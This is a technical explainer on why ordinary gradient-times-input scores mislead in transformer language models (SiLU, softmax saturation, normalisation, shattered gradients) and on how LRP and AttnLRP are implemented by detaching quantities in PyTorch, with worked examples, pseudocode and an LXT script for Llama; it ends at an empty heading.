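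$$\text{total at the inputs} = \text{total at the outputs} + 2\sum_i \operatorname{Cov}_i(m_i, x)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

The covariance runs over the positions that $i$ attends to, weighted by attention. It is large when the query–key products rise and fall together with the vectors that supply the content. That is likely, because the head computes the products from those same vectors. (Ali and colleagues state the result for centred inputs, but both extra terms in their general formula reduce to this covariance without centring.)

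Suppose every vector is a single number, all matrices are 1, and a query of 1 attends to two tokens with the values 2 and 0. The query–key products are also 2 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 1.76. The first token gets a score of 1.76 for its content and another 0.42 for its effect on the attention weights. The query also gets 0.42, so the scores add up to 2.60, about 48% more than the output.

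### Activation functions

Llama's MLP blocks use the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\operatorname{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Unlike ReLU, SiLU is not homogeneous, so the error depends on the input. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.731 and the ordinary score is 0.928, which has the right sign but is too large. At $x = -2$ the output is −0.238 but the score is +0.182, which has the wrong sign.

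The sign flips because, as $x$ decreases from zero, SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.278 near $x = -1.28$ and then rises back towards zero. Its derivative at −2 is therefore negative, and multiplying it by the negative input gives a positive score. But setting the input to zero would raise the output from −0.238 to 0, so the input's actual contribution was negative. A token that helped push the neuron to −2 gets credit of the wrong sign. GELU, the activation function in BERT, has a similar dip.

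### Saturation

Softmax can also make a decisive input look unimportant. Suppose a head attends to two positions with query–key products of 5 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The first position gets an attention weight of 0.993, which is also the output. The derivative of that weight with respect to the first product is $0.993 \times 0.007 \approx 0.0066$, so the ordinary score of the product is $5 \times 0.0066 \approx 0.033$. Setting the product to 0 would split the attention evenly and lower the output by 0.493, about fifteen times that score.

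If a head puts nearly all its attention on the right sentence of the Everest passage, a slight change to the key of "1922" barely changes the attention weight. This gradient shrinks as the attention becomes more concentrated, so the token gets little credit through this route.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this pattern in Pythia-12B, an open language model. To find the internal components that mattered for an output, they replaced a component's vector with the one it had on a different prompt and measured the change. They compared this change with the gradient estimate, which multiplies the difference between the two vectors by the gradient. Many queries and keys with large real effects ranked low by the estimate, often when the replacement had changed the attention weights considerably. Most of these misses disappeared when the researchers recomputed the softmax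 exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the model. The exact step took less compute than two extra forward runs.

The softmax is also flat where attention weights are near zero. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its query–key product has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. The gradient for a position that the head ignores is therefore small, even if a larger change would redirect attention there. How much this matters depends on how much of the effect runs through the attention weights. In the paper's measurements, freezing those weights preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a component's whole state. The paper also cites Sharkey and colleagues, who in 2025 listed the adequacy of such first-order estimates as an open problem.

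A gradient can vanish even when no single attention weight is close to 1. Let $a_j$ be the attention weights and $g_j$ the derivative of the target with respect to each of them. Edin and colleagues write the derivative with respect to the query–key product $m_j$ as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions with noticeable attention carry the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero and so is the derivative. For example, suppose the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first position moves its attention to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1 unless both are suppressed. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when a prompt states a fact twice.

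Edin and colleagues searched for this problem among the most important 1% of attention weights, counting a case when at least two positions each had more than 1% of the attention and nearly equal $g$ values. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest query–key products together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The gradient still correctly gives the effect of a small change to one position. They accept that whether to estimate the joint effect instead depends on the causal question.

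Kramár and colleagues describe how gradients can also miss an important component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is +1, but overestimating the reduction by a tenth shrinks the estimated total to 0.1. Two of the worst misses they examined among MLP neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

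### Shattered gradients

Apart from these errors at particular layers, the gradient at a single point can be noisy. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using randomly weighted networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, the gradients at neighbouring inputs looked unrelated, like white noise.

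A ReLU neuron passes a signal for some inputs and blocks it for others, and the gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network that are open for the given input. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the neurons in each layer are active for any typical input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. So at each layer, a path that is open for one input has a 50% chance of being open for the other. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the gradients for the two inputs is $1/2^L$, which is below a thousandth for ten layers.

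A noisy gradient is a poor basis for attribution because a small change to the embedding could change the scores considerably while barely affecting the model's output. The noise also makes the Taylor approximation less reliable.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as the residual stream does, reduce the problem. On their own, they give a correlation of $(3/4)^L$ across $L$ layers, or about 0.06 for ten layers. With batch normalisation, the correlation falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For 100 layers with batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is also scaled down to a tenth.

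Transformers also have skip connections and normalisation, but they normalise each token's vector separately and mostly use smoother activation functions. Balduzzi and colleagues studied shattering to explain why deep networks are hard to train, rather than to assess attribution. Their analysis covers only untrained networks, and they expect shattering to lessen during training. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) blame shattering for noisy attributions in deep models. The theory makes this plausible but does not establish how much of the noise in a trained language model comes from shattering.

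### Which failures matter most

Ali and colleagues named attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable scores. To test this, they detached the attention weights, the LayerNorm denominator, or both, and kept the true gradient everywhere else, including at the activation functions. Because detaching leaves the model's output unchanged, any difference in the scores comes from the altered layers. They used seven text datasets (film reviews, tweets and dialogue) and two datasets for graph transformers, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits.

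Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on one dataset of film reviews and on the digits by comparing each output with the sum of its scores. With both changes, the sums followed the outputs closely, and they attribute the small remaining differences to biases. The sums of the ordinary scores were much further from the outputs, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated with them.

Next they tested whether the scores ranked the inputs well. For text, they replaced every token with an "unknown" token, restored the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the probability of the correct class along the way. The area under this curve is higher if the tokens that matter most come back first. For four of the datasets, the results were:

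| Layers changed | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Tweets (emotions) | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary score) | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention heads | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.948 |
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.324 |

Most of the improvement comes from the change to LayerNorm. Changing only the attention heads generally helped less, and on IMDB it slightly lowered the result. A second test removed tokens in order of absolute score, smallest first, and measured the squared difference in the model's logits, where smaller is better. On SST-2, this difference fell from 2.10 with the ordinary score to 1.56 with both changes.

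The digits are an exception, since their ordinary scores had the worst totals but ranked the parts of the image almost as well as the conserving scores did. A bad total is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is bad. The models were small classifiers (the one for SST-2 was 81.3% accurate), so the results may not carry over to large models that generate text.

Edin and colleagues provide some evidence on newer language models. They corrected the backward pass for normalisation, products and attention self-repair together, then left out one correction at a time. They measured comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the highest-scoring tokens lowers the prediction more. For Llama-3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness was 0.69 with all three corrections, 0.36 without the one for normalisation, 0.45 without the one for products, and 0.68 without the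 one for self-repair. For Gemma-2 2B, the correction for products mattered most, and leaving it out lowered comprehensiveness from 0.59 to 0.09. The corrections did not always help. On Qwen-2.5 3B, comprehensiveness rose from 0.61 to 0.67 without the one for normalisation. Self-repair was common, but correcting for it made little difference on this test.

### Keeping the true gradient and averaging it

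Since a gradient at one point can mislead, one response is to use the true gradient at many points. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves all the embeddings $e$ in a straight line from a reference $r$ to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - r_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(r + \alpha(e - r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

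The scores add up exactly to $f(e) - f(r)$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging over $m$ points, which takes $m$ forward and backward passes instead of one.

With a reference of zero, this corrects several of the examples above. In the product $0.5 \times 4$, each factor now gets a score of 1, for a total of 2. The SiLU input of −2 gets −0.238. The query–key product of 5 gets 0.493, because the path starts where the softmax is not yet saturated.

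Normalisation remains difficult because the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 4)$ contains only multiples of the same vector, and RMSNorm gives nearly the same output for all of them. With a stabiliser of 0.00001, the output jumps from 0 to about 0.849 within the first hundredth of the path. The exact integral gives the two coordinates scores of about +4.49 and −3.65. Their total is right, but both are far larger in magnitude than the output, because the gradient of RMSNorm grows as the vector shrinks. An average over 50 evenly spaced points misses most of the jump and gives about +3.2 and −3.2, which again add up to nearly zero. How serious this is in a real model depends on the size of its embeddings relative to the stabiliser.

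The user also has to choose the reference, and zero is a doubtful stand-in for an absent token. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) compared several references in BERT. They applied integrated gradients to the attention and MLP blocks separately and checked whether the combined result matched the result for the whole layer. The match depended mostly on the reference for the attention block and hardly at all on the one for the MLP block. The path is also a choice, and Suzuki and colleagues used a straight one because it is simple and takes little computation. Points along it generally aren't the embeddings of any token, and Ferrando and colleagues mention later versions of the method that try to account for this.

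SmoothGrad, also from 2017, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{e_i} f(e + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The contribution score is the dot product of this average with $e_i$. This method needs no reference, but the user has to choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies, and each copy needs its own backward pass. Averaging reduces the erratic part of a shattered gradient, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. In the attention example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the query–key product of 5 raises its score only from 0.033 to about 0.05, while the actual effect is 0.493. More noise would help, but it would also move the embeddings further from any the model was trained on.

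How well integrated gradients works depends on the model. In a comparison by Edin and colleagues on six datasets, its comprehensiveness with Gemma-2 2B was 0.47 to 0.62, against 0.03 to 0.40 for the ordinary score. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, it stayed at or below 0.03 on five of the six datasets, while the ordinary score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. Achtibat and colleagues report that neither integrated gradients nor SmoothGrad solved the noise problem in large transformers.

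Arras and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison, partly because of the added computation but mainly because of the settings. Earlier work on images had shown that these can change the explanations considerably, and someone explaining a real output usually has no known correct answer to tune them against. This is less of a problem for the number of points in integrated gradients, because one can add points until the scores sum to $f(e) - f(r)$. But this property, completeness, holds for any reference, so it can't help to choose one. One could also choose settings by removing high-scoring text and measuring the effect, as Edin and colleagues did to set a parameter of their own method, but this requires many more runs of the model and favours settings that suit the particular way of removing text.

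## How Arras et al. change the backward pass

Arras and colleagues rewrite a few of the model's layers so that each returns the same output as before but passes back a different gradient. They do this with PyTorch's `detach()` method, which makes the backward pass treat a value as a constant. When the right quantities are detached, any activation multiplied by its modified gradient equals the relevance that LRP would assign to it. At the input embeddings, this product is the modified score.

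The backward pass needs to change only at the normalisation layers, the activation functions and the products between computed quantities. It stays the same for the linear layers, which hold most of the model's weights.

Arras and colleagues credit the technique to Eberle and colleagues, who used it in 2023. As far as Arras and colleagues know, that work was also the first to apply LRP to a complete transformer. Earlier versions used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and left the activation functions in the MLP blocks unchanged. In 2024 Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the technique for state space models, a different architecture for processing sequences. Arras and colleagues knew of no complete proof that the technique gives the same relevances as the explicit rules, so they provide one for each type of layer. They also extend the technique from LRP to AttnLRP.

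### Why a gradient can carry relevance

Let $D(z)$ be the value that the changed backward pass stores at a number $z$ inside the model. In an unchanged backward pass, $D(z)$ would be the derivative of the target with respect to $z$. The claim is that the relevance of every such number is

$$R(z) = z\,D(z)$$

The equation holds at the target, where the backward pass starts with $D = 1$ and LRP starts with the target's own value as its relevance. It is then enough to show, for each type of layer, that if the equation holds at the outputs, it also holds at the inputs. Applying this from the last layer to the first shows that the equation holds at the embeddings. Where one number feeds several layers, as in the residual stream, the chain rule sums the incoming gradients and LRP sums the incoming relevances, so the equation still holds.

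For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the usual LRP rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R(z_j)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small stabiliser, like the one in the normalisation layers. The ordinary backward pass through the same layer computes $D(x_i) = \sum_j w_{ij} D(z_j)$. Multiplying both sides by $x_i$ and replacing $D(z_j)$ with $R(z_j)/z_j$ gives

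$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R(z_j)$$

which is the LRP rule with $\epsilon = 0$. A linear layer therefore needs no change.

The backward pass also needs no stabiliser, because the software never carries out the division. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to an output of 0.01, and $D = 2$ at that output. The output's relevance is 0.02. The explicit rule divides the contributions by 0.01, which gives shares of 500 and −499 and relevances of 10 and −9.98. The backward pass gets the same relevances directly, as $5 \times 2$ and $-4.99 \times 2$. With the explicit rule, the stabiliser shrinks the relevances, and an output no larger than $\epsilon$ loses at least half its relevance. LXT sets $\epsilon$ to 0.000001 in an example of its explicit method, so the loss matters only for outputs very close to zero. LXT's two implementations of AttnLRP, which it describes as identical,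 give the same results apart from the effects of this stabiliser and rounding.

The equation holds at hidden layers as well as at the embeddings. Tan and colleagues use this to trace links between tokens inside the model. They start a backward pass from one token's vector in an upper layer and multiply the resulting gradients by the vectors in a lower layer. Repeating this for every token gives a matrix of contributions from the lower layer to the upper one.

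### Activation functions

An activation function $g$ has one input and one output, so LRP passes the output's whole relevance to the input. Achtibat and colleagues call this the identity rule. To get it from a gradient, Arras and colleagues replace $g(z)$ with

$$\hat{y} = z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]$$

where square brackets mark a detached quantity. The value is still $g(z)$, but the backward pass now sees $z$ times a constant, so $D(z) = \frac{g(z)}{z}\,D(\hat{y})$. Multiplying by $z$ gives $R(z) = g(z)\,D(\hat{y}) = R(\hat{y})$, as the rule requires.

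Geometrically, the change replaces the slope of the curve at $z$ with the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point on the curve. For SiLU at −2, the curve's slope is −0.091, which gave the misleading score of +0.182. The line's slope is 0.119, so the score becomes $-2 \times 0.119 = -0.238$, the same as the output. The change makes no difference for ReLU, because the two slopes are equal at every input except zero.

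The fraction is undefined at $z = 0$, so Arras and colleagues set the output to a constant zero there, which makes the gradient zero too. No relevance is lost from the total, because an output of zero has none to pass on.

LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* follows the calculation through a plain MLP block, with $h = W_1 x$ and $z = W_2\operatorname{SiLU}(h)$. Applying the LRP rules one after another gives

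$$R(x) = x \odot W_1^{\top}\left(\frac{\operatorname{SiLU}(h)}{h} \odot W_2^{\top}\,\frac{R(z)}{z}\right)$$

where $\odot$ and the fractions work coordinate by coordinate. PyTorch already multiplies by $W_2^\top$ and $W_1^\top$ in its backward pass. The only difference is the fraction in the middle, where the ordinary backward pass would have the derivative of SiLU.

### Normalisation

For normalisation, the change is to detach the divisor. In RMSNorm, the layer becomes

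$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{x_i}{[r]}\,\gamma_i, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learned gain. With $r$ constant, the layer is linear and the proof for linear layers applies. In LayerNorm, the software detaches the standard deviation but leaves the subtraction of the mean alone, since that is linear already.

In the earlier example, RMSNorm turned $(3, 4)$ into a first output of 0.849, and the ordinary scores for that output were +0.543 and −0.543. With the divisor detached, the derivatives with respect to the first and second coordinates are $1/3.536 = 0.283$ and 0. The scores are therefore 0.849 and 0, which add up to the output. But the second coordinate also lowered the output by increasing the divisor, and its modified score omits this effect.

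This change comes from *XAI for Transformers*. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it by using a Taylor approximation around zero instead of around the actual input. At zero the divisor has no slope, so to first order each output depends only on its own input, which therefore receives all of the relevance. The derivation supports assigning the relevance to that input, but the approximation is very inaccurate. With a stabiliser of 0.00001, it gives a first output of about 949 in the example. The sharing rule avoids this problem by rescaling the result to match the actual output.

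### Products and the softmax

LRP and AttnLRP differ in how they treat products. LRP gives all the relevance of a product to one factor, which it treats as the signal, and none to the other, which it treats as a gate. Arras and colleagues had earlier proposed this rule for recurrent networks, where gates control how much of a signal gets through. In an attention head, the value is the signal and the attention weight is the gate, so the modified product is

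$$\hat{z} = [a]\,v$$

For $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, the value gets a score of 2 and the weight gets 0.

AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. To implement this, Arras and colleagues write the product as

$$\hat{z} = 0.5\,ab + [0.5\,ab]$$

The two halves add up to $ab$, but only one of them passes a gradient back. Thus $D(a) = 0.5\,b\,D(\hat{z})$, and multiplying by $a$ gives

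$$R(a) = 0.5\,ab\,D(\hat{z}) = 0.5\,R(\hat{z})$$

$b$ gets the other half by symmetry. In the example, the weight and the value each get a score of 1. In Edin and colleagues' example, where an input of 3 feeds both a query and a key, the gradient estimate of the input's effect falls from 360 to the correct 180.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced. If both factors start at zero, setting the first to its actual value leaves the product at zero, and then setting the second raises it to 2. Each factor comes second in one of the two orders, so each contributes 1 on average.

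The attention weights now have relevance of their own, and AttnLRP passes it through the softmax with the ordinary gradient. Let $m_i$ be the inputs of the softmax and $a_j$ its outputs. The derivative of $a_j$ with respect to $m_i$ is $a_j(1 - a_j)$ if $i = j$ and $-a_j a_i$ otherwise, so

$$R(m_i) = m_i \sum_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial m_i}\,D(a_j) = m_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

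This is the rule in Achtibat and colleagues' paper, which means that the softmax needs no change in the code.

To see the effect on a whole head, take the earlier example with two tokens whose values are 2 and 0. The query is 1, the query–key products are also 2 and 0, and the output is 1.76. The second token scores zero throughout, and the rest of the scores are:

| Method | First token's value | First token's key | Query | Total |
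|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| LRP | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.09 |

LRP's scores add up to the output, but they include nothing for the key's role in drawing attention to the first token. AttnLRP's scores include that role but add up to only 62% of the output.

AttnLRP does not solve saturation. It halves the gradient that reaches the softmax, so in the earlier example the score of the decisive query–key product drops from 0.033 to 0.017, even further below the product's actual effect of 0.493.

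### One transformer block in code

The following pseudocode applies the AttnLRP rules to one block of a Llama-style model. The function `rotate` encodes word order in the queries and keys.

```python
def halve(z):                    # same value, half the gradient
    return 0.5 * z + (0.5 * z).detach()

def norm(x, gain, eps=1e-5):     # RMSNorm with a constant divisor
    r = sqrt((x * x).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps)
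    return gain * x / r.detach()

def silu(z):                     # silu(z) / z equals sigmoid(z)
    return z * sigmoid(z).detach()

def block(x):
    h = norm(x, gain_1)
    q, k, v = rotate(W_q(h)), rotate(W_k(h)), W_v(h)
    m = halve(q @ k.T) / sqrt(d_h)
    a = softmax(m + causal_mask)           # ordinary gradient
    x = x + W_o(halve(a @ v))

    h = norm(x, gain_2)
    gated = silu(W_gate(h)) * W_up(h)
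    return x + W_down(halve(gated))
```

The function `silu` detaches the sigmoid instead of computing $g(z)/z$, so it never divides by zero. Replacing `halve(a @ v)` with `a.detach() @ v` computes LRP in the attention block instead. The other call to `halve` in that block then has no effect, because no gradient reaches the queries and keys.

LXT halves the gradients of the same three products: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two branches of a gated MLP. Some attention software computes the whole head in one step without making the query–key products available, so LXT halves the gradients of the query and the key separately instead. This has the same effect because both gradients are proportional to the gradient of the product. Halving the product's gradient as well would leave the query and key gradients at a quarter of their original size.

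Readers working from a short description can easily misjudge which products need the halving rule. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) summarises the same kind of changes in a table. The table lists the rule for gated MLPs and for attention weights and values, but not for queries and keys. Following it literally would double the relevance of every query and key. In the example above, the key's score would be 0.21 instead of 0.105.

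Two code samples in LXT's documentation also contain errors. One is labeled RMSNorm but subtracts the mean, which makes it LayerNorm. The other, for SiLU, returns a variable that the function never defines. To test any implementation, one can run the model with and without the changes and compare the logits, which should agree apart from rounding. This test won't detect a missing `halve` or `detach`, because neither affects the forward pass. To detect those, one can run each changed layer alone and compare its scores with the ones derived above.

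### Why the scores may not add up to the logit

A linear layer with a bias passes back only part of its relevance to its inputs. If the inputs contribute 2 to an output and the bias contributes 1, the inputs get two thirds of the output's relevance and the bias gets the rest. Bach and colleagues treated the bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1, so the total relevance is conserved when that neuron is counted, but a list of token scores leaves out its share.

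Arras and colleagues suggest testing an implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the LRP scores add up to the altered model's logit. If they don't, the implementation has an error. Llama's linear layers have no biases, so they don't need to be altered for the test.

The test doesn't work for AttnLRP, because the softmax also absorbs relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that when all $N$ inputs of a softmax are zero, each output is still $1/N$, which they attribute to a virtual bias. Products and RMSNorm output zero when all their inputs are zero, so for these operations Achtibat and colleagues want the inputs to receive all the relevance. They also report that most attempts to force conservation at the softmax can make the calculation numerically unstable.

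The defence is reasonable, but the amount the virtual bias absorbs depends on the query–key products and on how concentrated the attention is, and both vary between heads and prompts. In the example with two tokens, the attention weights had a relevance of 0.88 and the query–key products received 0.21, so the softmax absorbed 0.67. Because this amount varies, the total of the AttnLRP scores is weak evidence of whether they are correct, and a score of 0.2 for a logit of 2 doesn't mean that the token accounts for a tenth of the logit.

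### What the change costs

The changed backward pass doesn't compute the derivative of the model's output, and in general its result isn't the derivative of any other function either. In the normalisation example, it gives $1/r$ for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. If these were the derivatives of some function, that function couldn't depend on the second coordinate, and so its derivative with respect to the first couldn't depend on the second either. But $1/r$ does, because $r$ includes the second coordinate.

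So the modified score, unlike the ordinary score, can't be read as an estimated effect. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* puts a tilde over the gradient symbol to mark the difference, but it also uses the average size of the modified scores in place of the average squared derivative of the model. This substitution may work well in practice, but it doesn't follow from the proofs.

LRP scores have a different exact interpretation. Suppose we record every attention weight, every divisor in the normalisation layers and every ratio $g(z)/z$ during the forward run, then hold them all fixed. If the model has no gated MLPs, this frozen model is linear in the embeddings, apart from biases. A token's LRP score is exactly how far the target would fall in the frozen model if the token's embedding became zero. The same holds for models with gated MLPs if we also freeze one branch of each MLP.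 However, the real model would compute new attention weights and divisors after such a change. AttnLRP lets the attention weights change with the embeddings, but its scores then have no equally simple interpretation.

The sharing rules are also partly conventions. For the product $0.5 \times 4$, LRP assigns 0 to the attention weight and 2 to the value, while AttnLRP assigns 1 to each. Both splits conserve the total. The Shapley argument for the equal split depends on starting both factors at zero, which is an odd choice for an attention weight because the weights in a head always add up to one. If a head attends to two positions and we start from an even split of attention, a weight of 0.5 is no change. The same Shapley calculation then gives the full 2 to the value and nothing to the weight, as LRP does.

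The choice affects the relative scores of tokens. When all the query–key products in a head are zero, the head averages the values, yet AttnLRP gives the values only half of the output's relevance. The other half goes to the attention weights and is lost at the softmax, where the rule multiplies it by zero. Content that travels through the value vectors of two successive attention blocks gets a quarter of the relevance it would have under LRP. The last token before the output is an exception, because its embedding can reach the logits through the residual stream without passing through any attention block. AttnLRP may therefore favour that token over the rest of the prompt. The variant that ranks tokens more accurately differs between model families, so it has to be found by testing.

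One alternative to the usual rule for linear layers shares relevance only among inputs with positive contributions. Arras and colleagues also implement it through a modified gradient. For the neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.99 and a relevance of 0.02, it gives 0.02 to the first input and nothing to the second, whereas the usual rule gave 10 and −9.98. Rules that favour positive contributions are common for images. Achtibat and colleagues use one in vision transformers to reduce noise, but they saw no such noise in language models and keep the usual rule there.

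### The objection about word order

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, object that all these rules ignore positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the text. Without them, attention would treat the tokens as an unordered set. Bakish et al. argue that if an output depends on word order, some of the relevance belongs to the positions, and existing methods either lose it or assign it wrongly.

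The argument is most straightforward for models such as GPT-2 and BERT, which add a learned position vector $p_i$ to each token's embedding $e_i$ before the first block. The same gradient arrives at both vectors, so the relevance of their sum splits as

$$R_i = e_i \cdot D + p_i \cdot D$$

where $D$ is now a vector with one entry per coordinate. The contribution score contains only the first term, so the scores don't add up to the total even without biases. In three sizes of DeiT, an image model that also adds position vectors, the positions accounted for 9% to 22% of the relevance. Computing the missing term takes one more dot product, and one can report it separately if the question is which words mattered.

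ALiBi, another positional encoding, reduces each query–key product by an amount that grows with the distance between the two tokens. The backward pass treats this amount as a constant, so it absorbs relevance as a bias does. AttnLRP splits a head's relevance equally between the values and the attention weights. If a head always attends to the previous token purely because of its position, hardly any of the attention weights' half reaches a token. LRP avoids this loss by assigning all the relevance to the values.

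The objection is weaker for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which use rotary encoding. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A rotation by a fixed angle is a linear layer without a bias, so it passes all of its relevance back to the query or key and from there towards the tokens. Bakish and colleagues prove a violation of conservation only for position vectors added at the input, and their proof for the other encodings starts by assuming that standard LRP conserves the total. For models with rotary encoding, the dispute is over whether the token or its position should get the credit.

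Bakish and colleagues also give an example in which existing rules assign zero to every token although the output is not zero. Two tokens pass through a single head with ALiBi whose query, key and value matrices are all zero, so the output depends only on a bias and the distance between the tokens. They conclude that the scores are unfaithful. But replacing either token with another word would not change the output, so zero is the correct score for how much each word mattered. Their calculation also omits the softmax, which would make the attention weights add up to one and the output equal the bias regardless of the tokens' positions.

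Their remedy, PA-LRP, treats each token as an embedding plus a separate positional input for each layer. With rotary encoding, each layer's positional input receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. The method then computes one score per token by adding the positional relevance from all layers to the embedding's relevance, counting only positive entries.

Bakish and colleagues compared it with AttnLRP in tests that add or remove tokens in order of their scores. In the results below for Llama 2 7B on film reviews, a higher area means the high-scoring tokens better preserve the model's prediction, and a lower error means the model's output changes less.

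| Method | Adding: area | Adding: error | Removing: area | Removing: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without separate positive sums per layer | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

PA-LRP is better than AttnLRP on all four measures here. On Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, it improved the area by about 3% for multiple-choice questions but by only 0.5% for predicting the next token. On a smaller model, TinyLlama, PA-LRP improved one error measure by 39%, and the 51% improvement the paper claims is for positional relevance alone. On another measure for TinyLlama, PA-LRP was slightly worse than AttnLRP.

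In the last row of the table, PA-LRP without the separate positive sums is worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. This makes it hard to credit the gains to positions, since the way of adding up relevance matters at least as much as including them. Bakish and colleagues don't report AttnLRP with a similar positive-only sum, a comparison that would separate the two effects.

It is also doubtful whether positional relevance in these models measures position. The rule computes it from the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, which depend on a token's content as well as its position. In the Everest passage, if a key for "1922" drew attention because of its meaning, its position would also get a high score. This may be why positional relevance alone did almost as well as AttnLRP in the table, and somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions. Moving tokens around without changing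 the words could help separate the effects of position and content.

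## Running the computation: time, memory and software

Once the changed layers pass back the right gradients, a short script can do the rest of the computation. The script below follows the LXT tutorial, but it attributes a whole recorded answer instead of one logit. `prompt_ids` and `answer_ids` hold the token IDs of the prompt and the answer, each with shape (1, length).

```python
import torch
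from lxt.efficient import monkey_patch
from transformers.models.llama import modeling_llama

monkey_patch(modeling_llama)                  # patch the model class
model = modeling_llama.LlamaForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct",       # load the weights
    torch_dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda")
model.requires_grad_(False)                   # freeze the parameters

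ids = torch.cat([prompt_ids, answer_ids], dim=1)
e = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).requires_grad_()
logits = model(inputs_embeds=e, use_cache=False).logits

n = prompt_ids.shape[1]
rows = logits[0, n-1:-1].float()              # one row per answer token
chosen = rows.gather(1, answer_ids[0].unsqueeze(1))
chosen.sum().backward()                       # select the target, run backward

scores = (e.grad.float() * e.detach().float()).sum(-1)[0]
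```

Calling `monkey_patch` replaces parts of the Llama code in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that supplies the model. Because this changes the class, every Llama model in the same program gets the altered backward pass. Training a model or computing ordinary scores for comparison is therefore best done in a separate program.

Freezing the parameters saves memory because PyTorch then doesn't compute and store a gradient for every weight. Those gradients would take up as much space as the weights themselves, and attribution doesn't use them. Setting `use_cache=False` turns off the key-value cache, which speeds up generation but is unnecessary for a single pass over the whole text.

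Recording the answer's token IDs is safer than recording its text, because a tokenizer may split the same text differently once the answer is joined to the prompt, and the scores would then explain tokens that the model never wrote. The slice `n-1:-1` selects the logits computed one position before each answer token, and `gather` picks that token's logit from each row. The result contains a signed score for every token, with the prompt's scores in the first `n` places.

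The last line converts both vectors to 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. The 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each number by up to 0.4%, and in this model every score is a sum of 2,048 products. LXT's tutorial multiplies first and converts before adding, so it rounds the products but not the sum.

### The measured speed-up

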